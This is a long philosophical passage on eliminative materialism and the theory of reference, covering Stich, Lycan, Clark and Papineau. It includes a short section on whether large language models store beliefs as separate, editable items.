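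If Clouseau's memory works like this, it makes no sense to ask whether he used his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that nothing in such a memory could plausibly count as a belief. They claimed only that eliminativism would be true if human memory worked like this. They also assumed that the network is an alternative to other psychological theories of memory. Someone who thinks it merely describes the hardware that runs a more orderly memory can accept the network and still hold that beliefs exist.

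Some critics suggested looking for beliefs in the network's activity. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on a particular pattern of values, and one could call this pattern the belief. But the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials and rarely think about it. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last. However, the same connection strengths produce all of its dispositions, so we still cannot say that one of them contributed to a given inference and another did not.

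Andy Clark proposed a way to answer the question about Clouseau without finding any separate parts. On his proposal, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose a woman sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled without believing that there was a crash, but she would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. So her belief about the crash caused the call and her belief about cats did not, however mixed up the two are in her memory.

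Stich replied that the test gives the wrong answer about Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau used only his belief about the train to draw his conclusion. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Because he might have reached the conclusion anyway, his belief about the train fails Clark's test for being a cause, even though it was the belief he used. Stich calls such conclusions overdetermined and thinks they are common, since people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

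Backup causes are also a problem for this kind of test in other cases. If a hospital has a standby generator, its lights would have been on even if the mains had failed, but the mains may still have lit them. An electrician can find out by tracing the current. Network A has no separate process to trace in this way, so Clark's test would have to identify the cause on its own, which it cannot do.

In a later book Clark denied that people ordinarily think of beliefs as straightforward causes. He adopted Daniel Dennett's view that we can truly ascribe beliefs to anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by doing so, whatever is inside it. He added that a believer must also be able to recognise its own mistakes in applying a concept and have conscious experiences that involve the concept. On this view a discovery about how memory stores information could not show that there are no beliefs.

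Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, objects that his cat could not meet the condition about mistakes, yet his family would certainly say it has beliefs. He also argues that philosophers cannot find out by reflection alone what ordinary people assume about belief, and admits that he is as guilty of trying as Clark is. This also counts against the 1990 argument, since Ramsey and colleagues supported propositional modularity with examples like Henry's keys rather than studies of what people think.

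### Evidence from larger networks

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if networks turned out to store propositions separately in some way that nobody had noticed. Researchers have since looked for such storage in language models, which are connectionist networks far larger than Network A. Chalmers (2025) reviews their results in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* and cites the 1990 paper when asking whether such systems have propositional attitudes.

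Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then scrambled the activity produced by the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gave this answer. By restoring the original activity in one part of the network at a time, they found that a certain middle layer was especially important for bringing "Paris" back. Researchers can also retrain such a layer so that the model puts the tower in Rome. The model then advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, much as a person would after changing a single belief.

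But the change does not carry over to everything it should affect. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the altered model does not name the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers also notes that "cheese" and "fromage" are treated quite separately, so what the researchers altered may have more to do with words than with a belief about the world.

Other recent work on language models is similarly divided. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) argues that although these models could spread all their linguistic information across many units, they encode some of it almost discretely. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that nobody can isolate or individually update the beliefs of a system that stores knowledge as statistical associations between strings of words. This claim is close to what Ramsey and colleagues said about Network A. The Eiffel Tower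 experiment suggests that it is too strong as a generalization, but the altered model's failures suggest that it is partly right.

Human memory may work differently from a language model. In a 2023 article cited by *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defend the hypothesis that people think in an inner code structured like sentences. If they are right, human memory could well contain the separate items that Ramsey and colleagues failed to find in their networks. The case for step 2 therefore looks weaker than it did in 1990. A connectionist network can apparently store some facts in places where researchers can find and alter them, so eliminativists need evidence about human memory in particular.

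Chalmers thinks scientists may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories, but he expects them to keep explaining both people and AI systems by something like goals and models of the world. We could still ask whether the new categories describe what people had been calling beliefs.

### Lycan's objection

In a 1988 book that Bishop and Stich quote, William Lycan says he would give up "fairly large chunks" of the common-sense theory of belief and still not conclude that there are no beliefs. He expects the word "belief" to refer to some kind of inner state that carries information, even if that state has only a few of the properties that people ascribe to beliefs. He compares the word to Putnam's example of "water".

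Suppose psychologists found that human memory works exactly like Network A. Lycan could accept this and say that beliefs are not separate items after all. People would still have been right to say that Clouseau had beliefs, but wrong to assume that he must have used one belief or the other.

Bishop and Stich show that Lycan's argument has the same form as the eliminativist's. The table below shows the two arguments side by side, including the steps that were implicit in the short version.

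| Step | Eliminativist | Lycan |
|---|---|---|
| Status of "belief" | It is a theoretical term of folk psychology | The same |
| Folk psychology | It is seriously false | It may well be seriously false |
| Theory of reference | A theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties that the theory describes | A theoretical term refers to whatever kind of thing is linked to its use by the right causal-historical chain |
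| What is in the head | Nothing has most of the properties that folk psychology ascribes to beliefs | Some information-bearing state is linked to the word "belief" by such a chain |
| Conclusion about the word | "Belief" refers to nothing | "Belief" refers to that state |
| From the word to the world | Something is a belief if and only if "is a belief" refers to it | The same |
| Conclusion | There are no beliefs | There are beliefs |

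The two descriptions of what is in the head are compatible, because an inner state could be what people have been talking about when they use the word "belief" and yet have few of the properties they ascribe to it. Lycan and an eliminativist could therefore agree on a complete neuroscience and still disagree about whether beliefs exist, because they have different theories of reference. Both also need to infer whether beliefs exist from whether the word "belief" refers, an inference that Bishop and Stich challenge.

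Churchland says that the laws in which a theoretical term appears fix its meaning, though he does not present his argument as one about reference. Pinder (2016) argues in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism* that Churchland's conclusion follows only if a description theory of reference is true.

### Whether each side proves too much

Each theory of reference seems to give absurd results when we apply it to other cases. The strict description theory requires every claim a theory makes to be true, so a few mistakes in folk psychology would eliminate beliefs. But the same rule would eliminate almost everything else we believe in, a result Stich calls "pan-eliminativism".

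Pinder replies that Churchland does not need such a strict theory, because he can let a term refer to whatever fits closely enough and argue that folk psychology is so badly wrong that nothing does. This avoids the absurd result, but it makes the 1990 argument harder to complete. Even if beliefs are not separate items, much else that people say about them could be true. People who see a dog nearby would still typically come to believe there is one, and people who say there is a cat in the yard would typically believe it. To conclude from the failure of propositional modularity alone that beliefs do not exist, we would have to treat modularity as central to the idea of belief, as emission was to the idea of phlogiston.

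Lycan's view has the opposite problem. Ramsey and colleagues object that if we can be wrong about so much and still be talking about beliefs, it is hard to see why we shouldn't say that phlogiston exists too, and is really oxygen.

Churchland makes a similar charge against *functionalists*, who define mental states by their causes and effects rather than by what they are made of. Alchemists thought a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. Churchland imagines an alchemist who, faced with modern chemistry, says that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being in whatever state makes a thing shine and melt. This alchemist would never have to admit that alchemy was wrong, and Churchland points out that the same move could save phlogiston.

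Lycan could answer the charge about phlogiston as Raatikainen does, by saying that chemists introduced the word by description, so it is empty even on the causal-historical theory. But then we need to know how people introduced the word "belief". If they introduced it as Jones did in Sellars's story, for inner episodes resembling speech, and there are no such episodes, then "belief" is empty for the same reason. If they introduced it for a state they had already noticed in themselves, it could refer to that state however badly they described it. We have Stahl's definition of phlogiston, but nobody recorded how people first came to talk about beliefs.

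In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues thought that the right theory of reference must lie somewhere in between, so that phlogiston would be eliminated without everything else being eliminated too. They did not say what that theory was, and by 1991 Stich had come to doubt that any theory was correct for such cases.

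## Stich's argument that the question may have no answer

A theory of reference that eliminates phlogiston without eliminating everything else is easy to construct, but Stich could not say what would make such a theory correct. A theory of planets is correct if it fits the planets, but it is less obvious what a theory of reference has to fit. Stich later recalled that philosophers of language had written almost nothing about this, although they had argued for years over which theory was best.

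In *Deconstructing the Mind*, Stich (1996) considered two views of what a theory of reference describes. It could describe how ordinary people think about reference, or a relation that scientists use in their explanations.

### Folk semantics

Philosophers usually test a theory of reference by asking what a word would refer to in an imagined case, as Kripke did with Gödel and Jonah. Anyone who shares his intuitions about those cases will count them against the description theory.

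In 1991 Stich asked why these judgments should be evidence of anything. He thought the most plausible explanation was that they come from a *tacit theory*, information that people use without being able to state it. A philosopher's theory of reference would then be correct if it described this tacit theory, which he called *folk semantics*. On this view the theory of reference is a branch of psychology, and a philosopher who consults only her own intuitions has data from only one person.

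People may have no tacit theory of reference to describe. Stich, in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992), points out that psychologists have found no everyday concept that people apply by a strict definition. People may classify an emu as a bird by comparing it with a typical bird, or with particular birds they know. Some psychologists think that people construct certain concepts on the spot to answer the question they face. If people construct their concept of reference this way, there is no stable theory behind their answers. In 1991 Stich mentioned doubts about the tacit theory but set them aside, because he thought his conclusions followed even if folk semantics exists.

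### Grammar and folk physics as models

If psychologists had a complete and accurate description of folk semantics, we would know what people tacitly believe about reference, but we could still ask whether those beliefs are right. In his 2009 replies, Stich compares two ways of answering that question.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers hold that speakers have a tacit grammar, and that a sentence is grammatical in a dialect simply because its speakers' tacit grammar allows it. So although a linguist can describe that grammar wrongly, there is no separate standard of grammaticality that the grammar itself could fail to meet.

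Stich illustrates this with an invented game, Stich-chess, which is ordinary chess with a few extra rules. Under one of them, a capture that leaves your opponent with only three pieces is checkmate. Because Stich made up the rule and memorised it, he knows without further evidence that such a capture is checkmate. Nobody could discover that he was mistaken, because the rule is part of what makes it checkmate. If folk semantics is like this, a word refers to whatever folk semantics implies it refers to.

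People also have a tacit physics, which they use when they catch balls and carry trays. But how objects move does not depend on what anyone thinks, and psychologists have found that important parts of this folk physics are false. Many people's expectations are closer to the medieval theory of impetus than to Newton's laws. On the impetus theory, a thrown object carries a force that gradually runs out. If folk semantics is like folk physics, it may be wrong about reference, and we would need a science to correct it.

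### Proto-science

Anthropologists can tell us how people in different cultures think of disease, but Stich observes that anyone who wants to know what disease is should study medicine. Someone who wants to know what reference is might likewise hope to ignore folk semantics and consult the science of reference.

No such science exists, but researchers in several fields seem to rely on some relation between words and things. A philosopher could try to work out what that relation must be for their explanations to succeed. Stich calls this the *proto-science* project. He took the method from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who had used it to study the notion of representation in computational psychology. Fields that might need such a relation include linguistics, anthropology, evolutionary biology and the history of science, and each might need a somewhat different one.

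Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" can illustrate how this might happen. A historian who wants to explain how other chemists used Priestley's reports to make the same gas might link the phrase to oxygen. A psychologist who wants to explain why Priestley expected the gas to absorb phlogiston might link it to whatever fits the description he had in mind, though nothing does. If both explanations are good, it seems pointless to ask which relation is really reference.

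If there are several such relations, eliminativism is several claims. In 1992 Stich concluded that eliminativism has no definite truth conditions until someone specifies an account of reference, and that it is probably true on some accounts and false on others. Jerry Fodor had written that the collapse of common-sense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". Stich replied that surely nobody thinks it would be catastrophic for eliminativism to be true on just any account of reference. Someone would have to argue that its truth on one particular account would be catastrophic, and he had no idea how such an argument would go.

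Stich had little evidence about what the sciences need. In 1996 he doubted that any of them makes real explanatory use of a relation like reference. By 2009 Devitt had persuaded him that the issue was at least contested and complicated for linguistics. If only linguists use such a relation, there are no competing relations from other sciences. Devitt and the philosopher Frank Jackson have each proposed a way to single out one relation, but it remains plausible that there are several.

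### The argument from indeterminacy

In 1991 Stich argued from folk semantics that eliminativism may be neither true nor false. With its implicit steps filled in, the argument is:

1. What a word refers to depends only on folk semantics.
2. Folk semantics gives no answer for the terms of a seriously false theory.
3. So if folk psychology is seriously false, there is no fact about whether "is a belief" refers to anything.
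4. There are beliefs if and only if "is a belief" refers to something.
5. So if folk psychology is seriously false, there is no fact about whether there are beliefs.

Stich's argument is a problem for eliminativists. If folk psychology is mostly true, "belief" refers to something on almost any theory of reference, and eliminativism is false. If folk psychology is seriously false, as eliminativists think, eliminativism has no truth value. So no amount of evidence against folk psychology would make eliminativism true. Lycan has the same problem, because "there are beliefs" would then have no truth value either.

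Step 1 requires the grammar model. Folk physics does not cover what happens at the centre of a star, but something happens there anyway. If folk semantics were like folk physics, it could fail to cover the word "belief" while there was still a fact about what the word referred to. In 1991 Stich gave grammar and physics as two examples of tacit theories, but did not argue that reference is more like grammar. The chess example from 2009 shows only that the grammar model is coherent.

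The same example helps explain how the question could have no answer. Chess players sometimes count pawns as pieces and sometimes don't. Suppose a capture leaves a player with a king, two knights and four pawns. This is checkmate in Stich-chess if pawns are not pieces, but not if they are. If the inventor of the rule never thought about pawns, and nothing else about the game settles the matter, there is no right answer. He could decide the matter by adding a rule about pawns, but he would not be discovering an answer that already existed.

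Stich gives two reasons for step 2. The first is that people develop everyday theories to deal with everyday situations, so we should expect gaps when we apply them to unusual cases. The second is a test that readers can try. They pick a theory they believe and a term central to it, imagine that the theory's claims turn out to be false one after another, and ask at each stage whether the term, as people used it in the old theory, referred to anything.

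For example, suppose scientists find that viruses contain no genetic material. Then they find that viruses do not multiply inside cells, then that people do not catch them from each other, and finally that the particles they had been calling viruses are a harmless by-product of illness. After the first discovery, most of us would probably say that scientists had been wrong about viruses. After the last, it is hard to know whether to say that or to say that there are no viruses.

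Stich reports that most people who imagine the theory to be seriously mistaken no longer have clear intuitions. He admits that this is an empirical claim and that he lacks the data to defend it properly.

Stich's 1996 essay describes an attempt to collect people's judgments about reference. Cohnitz (2007) recounts in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* that people read what Democritus said about atoms, or what Mendel said about genes, and then what modern scientists say. They were asked to assume that the modern account is correct and judge whether Democritus or Mendel was referring to the same things. After about a hundred responses, Stich had found so little agreement that he dropped the project. He concluded that people probably have no systematic, shared principles for judging what the terms of mistaken theories refer to.

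These responses are weak evidence for step 2. Someone who answered "no" about Democritus may have thought that he was referring to nothing, or to something else. Disagreement between people also doesn't show that each of them is undecided, because each could have a tacit theory that gives a definite answer, and their theories could differ. On the grammar model, "belief" might then refer to nothing in one person's dialect and to a brain state in another's. That would be strange, but there would still be a fact about what each person was referring to.

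A lack of clear intuitions also does not prove that folk semantics has a gap. Few English speakers can tell at a glance whether "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical. Linguists generally say that it is, because it follows from rules that speakers apply easily in shorter sentences. Folk semantics might similarly settle what "virus" refers to in the imagined case, even if nobody can confidently work out the answer.

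People also have quite clear intuitions about some seriously false theories. Few people hesitate to say that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, and hardly anyone would say the same of the sixteenth-century word "star". A defender of step 2 could reply that people learned these verdicts at school rather than working them out from folk semantics. Even so, the examples make it doubtful that folk semantics leaves every such case open. It may leave some open, and Papineau partly agrees with Stich about terms with imprecise definitions. But an argument about belief also needs a reason to think that "belief" would be one of those terms.

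### The argument from idiosyncrasy

Stich also argued in 1991 that even if folk semantics did give an answer, and it implied that predicates such as "believes that it will rain" refer to nobody, this would be "profoundly uninteresting".

Stich began with the causal-historical theory, which he considered the best available. On that theory, only some causal chains give a word its referent. The chain connecting his use of "Rebecca" to his daughter is quite unlike the one connecting "water" to water, and the chain for "quark" differs from both. He found nothing that such chains have in common except that we intuitively count them as reference.

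We could therefore have counted other chains instead. Stich imagines a family of alternative relations, which he calls REFERENCE\*, REFERENCE\*\* and so on, some only slightly different from reference and others very different. Even if "believes that it will rain" refers to nobody, it may REFER\* to a great many people. If the only thing wrong with REFERENCE\* is that our intuitions happen to favour reference, Stich sees no reason to care that the predicate refers to nobody. In the 1996 version, which Cohnitz quotes, he adds that the non-existence of beliefs would then be uninteresting too.

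The claim that these chains have so little in common is also empirical, and three examples are not much support for it. Stich refers readers to an earlier book for the details. Even if the claim is true, an arbitrary convention can be important. The British could just as well have driven on the right, but a driver in London has good reason to care that they drive on the left. Reference is important because people depend on it whenever they tell each other things, whereas nobody depends on REFERENCE\*.

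The further conclusion about beliefs is harder to accept. Suppose a jar of almonds is labeled "contains no peanuts". We could invent a relation on which the word "peanut" REFERS\* to the almonds, but this would make no difference to someone with a peanut allergy, who cares about what is in the jar. Similarly, if nobody has ever believed anything, then historians are wrong about why Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, no matter how many other relations philosophers can invent.

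### Whether the argument spreads to every term

The argument from idiosyncrasy applies just as well to things other than beliefs. Cohnitz reports that John Searle and Christopher Gauker pressed this objection, and that it convinced Stich that something was wrong. "Black hole" applies to something on some relations between words and things and to nothing on others, so by the same reasoning it would be uninteresting whether black holes exist. In 2009 Stich credited Jackson with helping to persuade him that the problem extends beyond eliminativism. Jackson's examples were "the big bang, cures for AIDS, Venus, and so on".

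The objection seems decisive against the argument from idiosyncrasy, because we can invent a REFERENCE\* for any word. Cohnitz thinks it also works against the argument from indeterminacy. But step 2 of that argument applies only to the terms of seriously false theories. Most of what astronomers believe about Venus is true, so folk semantics should apply to "Venus" without difficulty. If physicists discovered that almost everything they believed about black holes was false, it would not be absurd to say there was no fact about whether they had been talking about something real.

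Jackson's examples are a bigger problem for the idea that there are many equally good accounts of reference. The review of the 2009 volume in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the 1996 position as the view that there are several relations between words and things, each useful for a different theoretical purpose, so there is no correct answer about eliminativism. This reasoning seems to apply to every term. However, the useful relations might all link "Venus" to the same planet, as the description theory and the causal-historical theory both do. "Venus exists" would then be true whichever relation we chose, and the choice would matter only for terms such as "phlogiston" and "belief".

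It is still odd to make the existence of black holes depend on a theory of reference. Cohnitz describes a physicist who waits for such a theory to settle whether black holes exist, and then gets one answer from linguistics and another from cognitive psychology. Stich eventually rejected step 4's link between existence and reference, as he and Michael Bishop explained in 1998.

### How scientists decide

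Scientists have to decide whether to keep a word even if no theory of reference can settle the question. According to the publisher's summary of *Deconstructing the Mind*, Stich argues that science will not resolve disputes about what exists, such as whether there are beliefs. He expects a "pragmatic process" to settle them, with social and political considerations playing a major role.

The history of the word "atom" fits this picture fairly well. The word comes from the Greek for something that cannot be cut, and physicists kept it after they learned to split atoms. They could have announced that there were no atoms and chosen a new word for the things they were splitting. They may have kept the old one only because it was more convenient.

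But people can decide a question for practical or political reasons even when it has a right answer. A jury may convict a man because of his politics, and he still either committed the crime or did not. Scientists who eliminate something for political reasons may likewise have simply made a mistake, so Stich would need a separate argument that there was no fact for them to get wrong.

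## When an imprecise definition leaves existence open

Stich needed a reason to think that there is no fact for scientists to get wrong when they drop a word such as "caloric". Papineau offers one, but only for some terms. He thinks that nearly all theoretical terms have imprecise definitions, because usage doesn't settle which parts of the theory define the term and which only describe the thing it refers to. He argues that this usually doesn't matter, since such a term can still refer to exactly one thing. Occasionally it does matter, and then there may be no fact about whether the thing exists until somebody makes the definition more precise.

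### Defining claims and doubtful ones

Papineau divides what people believe about F into three groups:

- *Ty* ("yes") contains the claims that certainly help to define F.
- *Tp* ("perhaps") contains the claims for which nothing settles whether they help to define F.
- *Tn* ("no") contains the claims that certainly do not help to define F, although people accept them.

One of his examples is "atom". Suppose Ty contains the claims that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that they combine in simple whole-number ratios. Suppose Tp contains the claim that atoms have nuclei. Then there is no answer to whether something just like an atom, but without a nucleus, would count as one. Chemists do not need an answer, because all the things that actually fit the three claims in Ty have nuclei.

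Suppose that exactly one thing, *a*, fits Ty, and that *a* also fits everything in Tp. To make the definition precise, we must choose which claims from Tp to add to Ty, giving a definition D. Anything that fits D also fits Ty, because D includes all of Ty, so only *a* can fit D. And *a* does fit D, because it fits every claim in Ty and Tp. So F refers to *a* whichever claims we choose. If Tp has three claims, for example, there are eight possible definitions, and F refers to *a* under all of them.

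The same reasoning applies to elimination. If nothing fits Ty, nothing can fit D either, so F refers to nothing however anyone completes the definition. Suppose Ty for "phlogiston" includes the claim that it is a single substance that all burning bodies give off. In that case, chemists discovered that there is no phlogiston without having to decide anything about the word. Stich had argued that our tacit theory of reference does not settle whether the terms of a seriously false theory refer. On Papineau's model it can settle this, depending on which of the theory's claims are false.

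### Three things that might be in a well

Suppose many people in a village have stomach pains. The doctor thinks something in the well is causing them and calls it "wellbane", and soon everyone uses the word. Ty contains the claim that wellbane is in the water and causes the pains. Tp contains the claim that wellbane is alive, which the villagers have always assumed without asking whether wellbane has to be alive. Tn contains the claim that it got into the well during the spring flood. The table shows three results that a laboratory might report.

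| Result | What is in the water | Causes the pains (Ty) | Alive (Tp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a bacterium | yes | yes |
| 1 | iron | no | no |
| 2 | a bacterium | yes | yes |
| 2 | lead | yes | no |
| 3 | lead | yes | no |
| 3 | algae | no | yes |

Result 1 is harmless. "Wellbane" refers to the bacterium whether or not being alive is part of the definition. If the bacterium was there before the flood, the villagers were wrong about when wellbane arrived.

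In result 2, the bacterium and the lead each cause pains. If wellbane has to be alive, it is the bacterium, but otherwise both fit the definition. The formula Papineau takes from Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis requires a unique referent, so he says that in such cases it is open what the term refers to, if anything.

The words "if any" seem to come from the formula rather than from the way people talk. If two species of bacteria were causing the pains, both would fit every version of the definition, and the formula would absurdly imply that there was no wellbane in the well. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, avoids this by saying that a term with two equally good candidates refers to both equally. In *Many, but Almost One*, he made a related point about a rusty nail. No sharp line separates the steel from the rust, so many slightly different objects have some claim to be the nail, but it would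 be absurd to conclude that there are many nails or none. If a term can have more than one candidate in this way, result 2 leaves open what wellbane is but not whether there is any.

Result 3 is the only one of the three that leaves open whether wellbane exists. In it, only the lead causes pains. If wellbane need not be alive, it is lead, and the villagers were wrong to think it was alive. If it must be alive, there is no wellbane in the well. Even a complete laboratory analysis of the water would not settle this, because nothing in the villagers' earlier use of the word favours either answer.

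### One word for two quantities

Papineau's examples of terms with several candidates include "gene" and "mass". Hartry Field had already discussed "mass" in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newtonian physicists used the word for what they thought was one quantity, but the theory of relativity distinguishes two. A body's *rest mass*, or proper mass, is the same at every speed, while its *relativistic mass* increases with speed. For example, a body with a rest mass of 4 kilograms has a relativistic mass of 5 kilograms at 60 per cent of the speed of light. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field's view is that there is no fact about which of these the Newtonians' word referred to, and that we should say it *partially referred* to both.

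On this view, a Newtonian's sentence is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither. The table applies the rule to five sentences.

| Sentence | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth has more mass than the Moon | true | true | true |
| A body's mass stays the same as it speeds up | true | false | neither |
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | false | true | neither |
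| The last two sentences are both true | false | false | false |
| There is such a thing as mass | true | true | true |

The fourth sentence shows where Newtonian physics went wrong. No single quantity does both jobs, but physicists could admit this without concluding that there was no mass. They discovered two quantities and had to decide what to call them. Most physicists today use "mass" for rest mass. If they had used it for the other quantity, they would have stated the same laws in different words.

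Field's proposal also helps with a problem for Kitcher's theory of reference, which may require a historian to say which of a past scientist's beliefs fixed the reference of a word. In *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, Thorsteinsson (2017) points out that historians make this choice in hindsight and that the scientists never made it. He turns to partial reference to avoid the problem, since a historian can then say that "mass" partially referred to both quantities without claiming that Newton preferred one.

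But the existence of mass is safe only if no acceptable definition requires one quantity to play both roles. If the second and third sentences were both in Tp, one way to complete the definition would be to add both, and nothing would fit the result. "Mass" would then be more like "wellbane" in result 3. Defenders of Field can reply that physicists never treated the combination as essential, since hardly any of them reacted to relativity by denying that bodies have mass. This is fairly good evidence, but the reaction came after the discovery, when physicists may already have been changing what they meant by "mass".

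### Beliefs, straight lines and caloric

Papineau thinks that "belief" would be like "wellbane" in result 3 if Ramsey, Stich and Garon were right about human memory. Suppose Tp includes the claim that beliefs are separate inner causes, and people have states that fit everything in Ty for "belief" but are not separate inner causes. It would then be indeterminate whether those states are beliefs. Papineau does not think memory works like this, but he agrees with Stich that there is no determinate answer to whether the argument from connectionism to eliminativism succeeds. He does not accept Stich's further claim that the reference relation our intuitions pick out is unimportant.

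Papineau's model allows eliminativism to be true, which it would be if nothing fitted Ty. Stich's argument did not allow this, because it implied that if folk psychology was seriously false, the claim that there are no beliefs had no truth value. Ty might include the assumption that people's beliefs usually respond to what they see and help to guide what they do. If neuroscientists found no states like that, they would have discovered that there are no beliefs. Ramsey and his colleagues did not claim anything so drastic, since a memory like their network could still do both.

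Papineau finds the same pattern in geometry. People took a straight line to be the shortest path between two points, and assumed that such lines obey Euclid's geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. According to general relativity, shortest paths in physical space do not exactly obey Euclid's geometry. We could conclude that physical space contains no straight lines, or that it contains straight lines that are not Euclidean. Nobody had needed to choose before, because everyone thought that the shortest paths were also Euclidean.

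He proposes tightening the definition once a discovery shows that the gap matters. The statement "there are straight lines in physical space" becomes false if we add Euclid's geometry to the definition of "straight line" and true if we leave it out. He doubts that anything makes one choice the correct one. The choice does not change the shape of space, just as the villagers' choice about "wellbane" would not remove the lead from their water.

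He compares "electricity" with "caloric" to show that scientists have no rule for such choices. People thought each was a fluid that flowed between bodies, and both theories were wrong, yet we say that electricity exists and caloric does not. He suggests the reason is probably social. Researchers who want to be seen as continuing a tradition keep its words, while those who want to break with it say that the old thing never existed.

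He gives no historical evidence for this, and "caloric" has a simpler explanation. Lavoisier and his colleagues introduced the word in the 1780s to distinguish the supposed fluid from the heat people feel, so being a fluid was probably in Ty. When physicists gave up the fluid, they dropped "caloric" and kept "heat", much as they dropped "the electric fluid" and kept "electricity". If this is right, the two cases are more alike than he suggests, and physicists discovered that there was no caloric.

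### Can anyone tell which claims define a term?

The most serious objection to Papineau's model is that nothing separates the claims that define a term from the other things people believe about it. W. V. O. Quine argued that there is no principled line between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. If he was right, it is hard to see how anyone could sort claims into Ty and Tn.

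The model works only if there are some claims in both Ty and Tn. If no claim were certainly in Ty, the weakest acceptable definition of "atom" would contain nothing, and everything would fit it. No term could then meet the condition for harmless imprecision. If no claim were certainly in Tn, every belief about stars would be in Tp. A single false belief about them, such as that they sit on a sphere, would then make it indeterminate whether there are stars.

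Papineau grants that for many claims there is no fact about whether they define a term, and that is why he has a middle group. The boundaries of that group can be vague too. Anyone who is unsure whether a claim belongs in Ty or Tp can put it in Tp, and anyone unsure between Tp and Tn can do the same. Reference stays determinate if the claims left in Ty still fit only one thing and that thing fits the enlarged Tp. He thinks it is an empirical question whether a community treats claims in this way, and that we can investigate it by asking people what they would say if they turned out to be wrong. The villagers would get three questions:

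1. What if nothing in the water causes the pains? If they would say that there is no wellbane, the claim is in Ty.
2. What if something in the water causes them but is not alive? If they are unsure whether it would be wellbane, the claim is in Tp.
3. What if something alive in the water causes them but was there before the flood? If they would say that wellbane arrived earlier than they thought, the claim is in Tn.

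People need not all give the same answers. One villager might put being alive in Ty and another in Tn, but in result 1 both would refer to the bacterium.

An obvious difficulty is that people may predict their own reactions badly. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1750 what to say if shortest paths turned out not to obey Euclid's geometry, the mathematician might well have answered that there would then be no straight lines. Yet many physicists who accept general relativity are happy to call such paths straight. Perhaps the mathematician would have been wrong about how people used the phrase, or perhaps its meaning has changed since. Papineau allows that people can change a word's meaning and keep using it, but he would want further evidence of a change, such as an announcement. Scientists rarely announce such changes, so we often cannot tell whether they discovered that a claim was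 never part of a definition or decided to remove it.

It is also unclear whom to ask. In *Error theory and motivation*, the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines an explorer who can use the word "phlogiston" competently but knows little of the theory behind it. The explorer would have deferred to the chemists of the day, so their answers are the ones that matter. Joyce also describes a test that does not require people to predict what they would say. Suppose we meet a people whose language we can mostly translate, and they have a word that resembles "phlogiston". A claim about phlogiston is "non-negotiable" if we would refuse to translate their word as "phlogiston" after learning that they reject the claim.

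One of Joyce's examples is the claim that soot consists almost entirely of phlogiston. He asks readers to pretend that this claim is non-negotiable, but it does not seem to be. If a foreign chemist agreed with Stahl about everything except soot, we would probably translate the chemist's word as "phlogiston" and say that the two disagreed about soot. We would hesitate much more if the chemist held that the substance entered bodies when they burned. The test gives plausible results in these cases, but a translator who hesitates has only found another claim that belongs in Tp.

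Papineau's alternative is to weight the claims and require a reasonably high score, so no single claim has to be in Ty. Suppose any pass mark between 50 and 80 per cent would fit how people use the word. If one candidate scores 90 and the others score less than 50, the term refers to that candidate. If the best candidate scores 30, the term refers to nothing. If the best candidate scores 65, existence is open. This is a better reply to Quine because nobody has to draw a sharp line, but it still requires facts about how much weight people give to each claim.

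### Candidates that nearly deserve the name

Lewis also treats fit as a matter of degree. If a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever did certain things, and nobody did all of them, the name may refer to the person who came closest. *Naming the Colours* (Lewis 1997) applies the same idea to the properties that physics offers as candidates for being colours. These may deserve the name well enough even if they do not fit everything people ordinarily believe about colour. But a theory on which colours do not exist, or on which nobody can detect them, departs too far from those beliefs.

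How good a candidate must be may depend on how strictly we are speaking. Lewis treats moral and other values this way in *Dispositional theories of value*. Roughly, he holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully as possible. But we might have been made so that we were disposed to value other things. Many people think that real values could not depend on us in this way, and nothing fits that conception perfectly. So strictly speaking there are no values, as J. L. Mackie's *error theory* of morality implies, but loosely speaking there are many, because the things we would value under ideal conditions come close enough.

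Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium, reaches a similar choice from a different theory. He proposes that an action is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One such principle might be that relieving someone's pain makes an action desirable, other things being equal. If there are no such principles, every judgement that an action is right is strictly speaking false. We could then accept the error theory, or we could conclude that "rightness isn't everything we thought it was". Joyce later argued in *Metaethical pluralism* that it may be permissible either to believe or to deny that moral properties are part of the natural world.

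On this approach we can discover whether anything fits our conception of value perfectly and how close the best candidate comes, but we have to decide how close is close enough. A critic could complain that this makes elimination too easy for anyone who speaks strictly. Hardly anything fits all our beliefs about it, so strictly speaking nothing would have been a star as people in the sixteenth century conceived of stars. Lewis would presumably answer that we seldom have a reason to speak so strictly about stars, whereas in ethics some people think the missing feature is what mattered most about value. That may be true, but people who care about different features could then disagree about whether value exists without either being mistaken.

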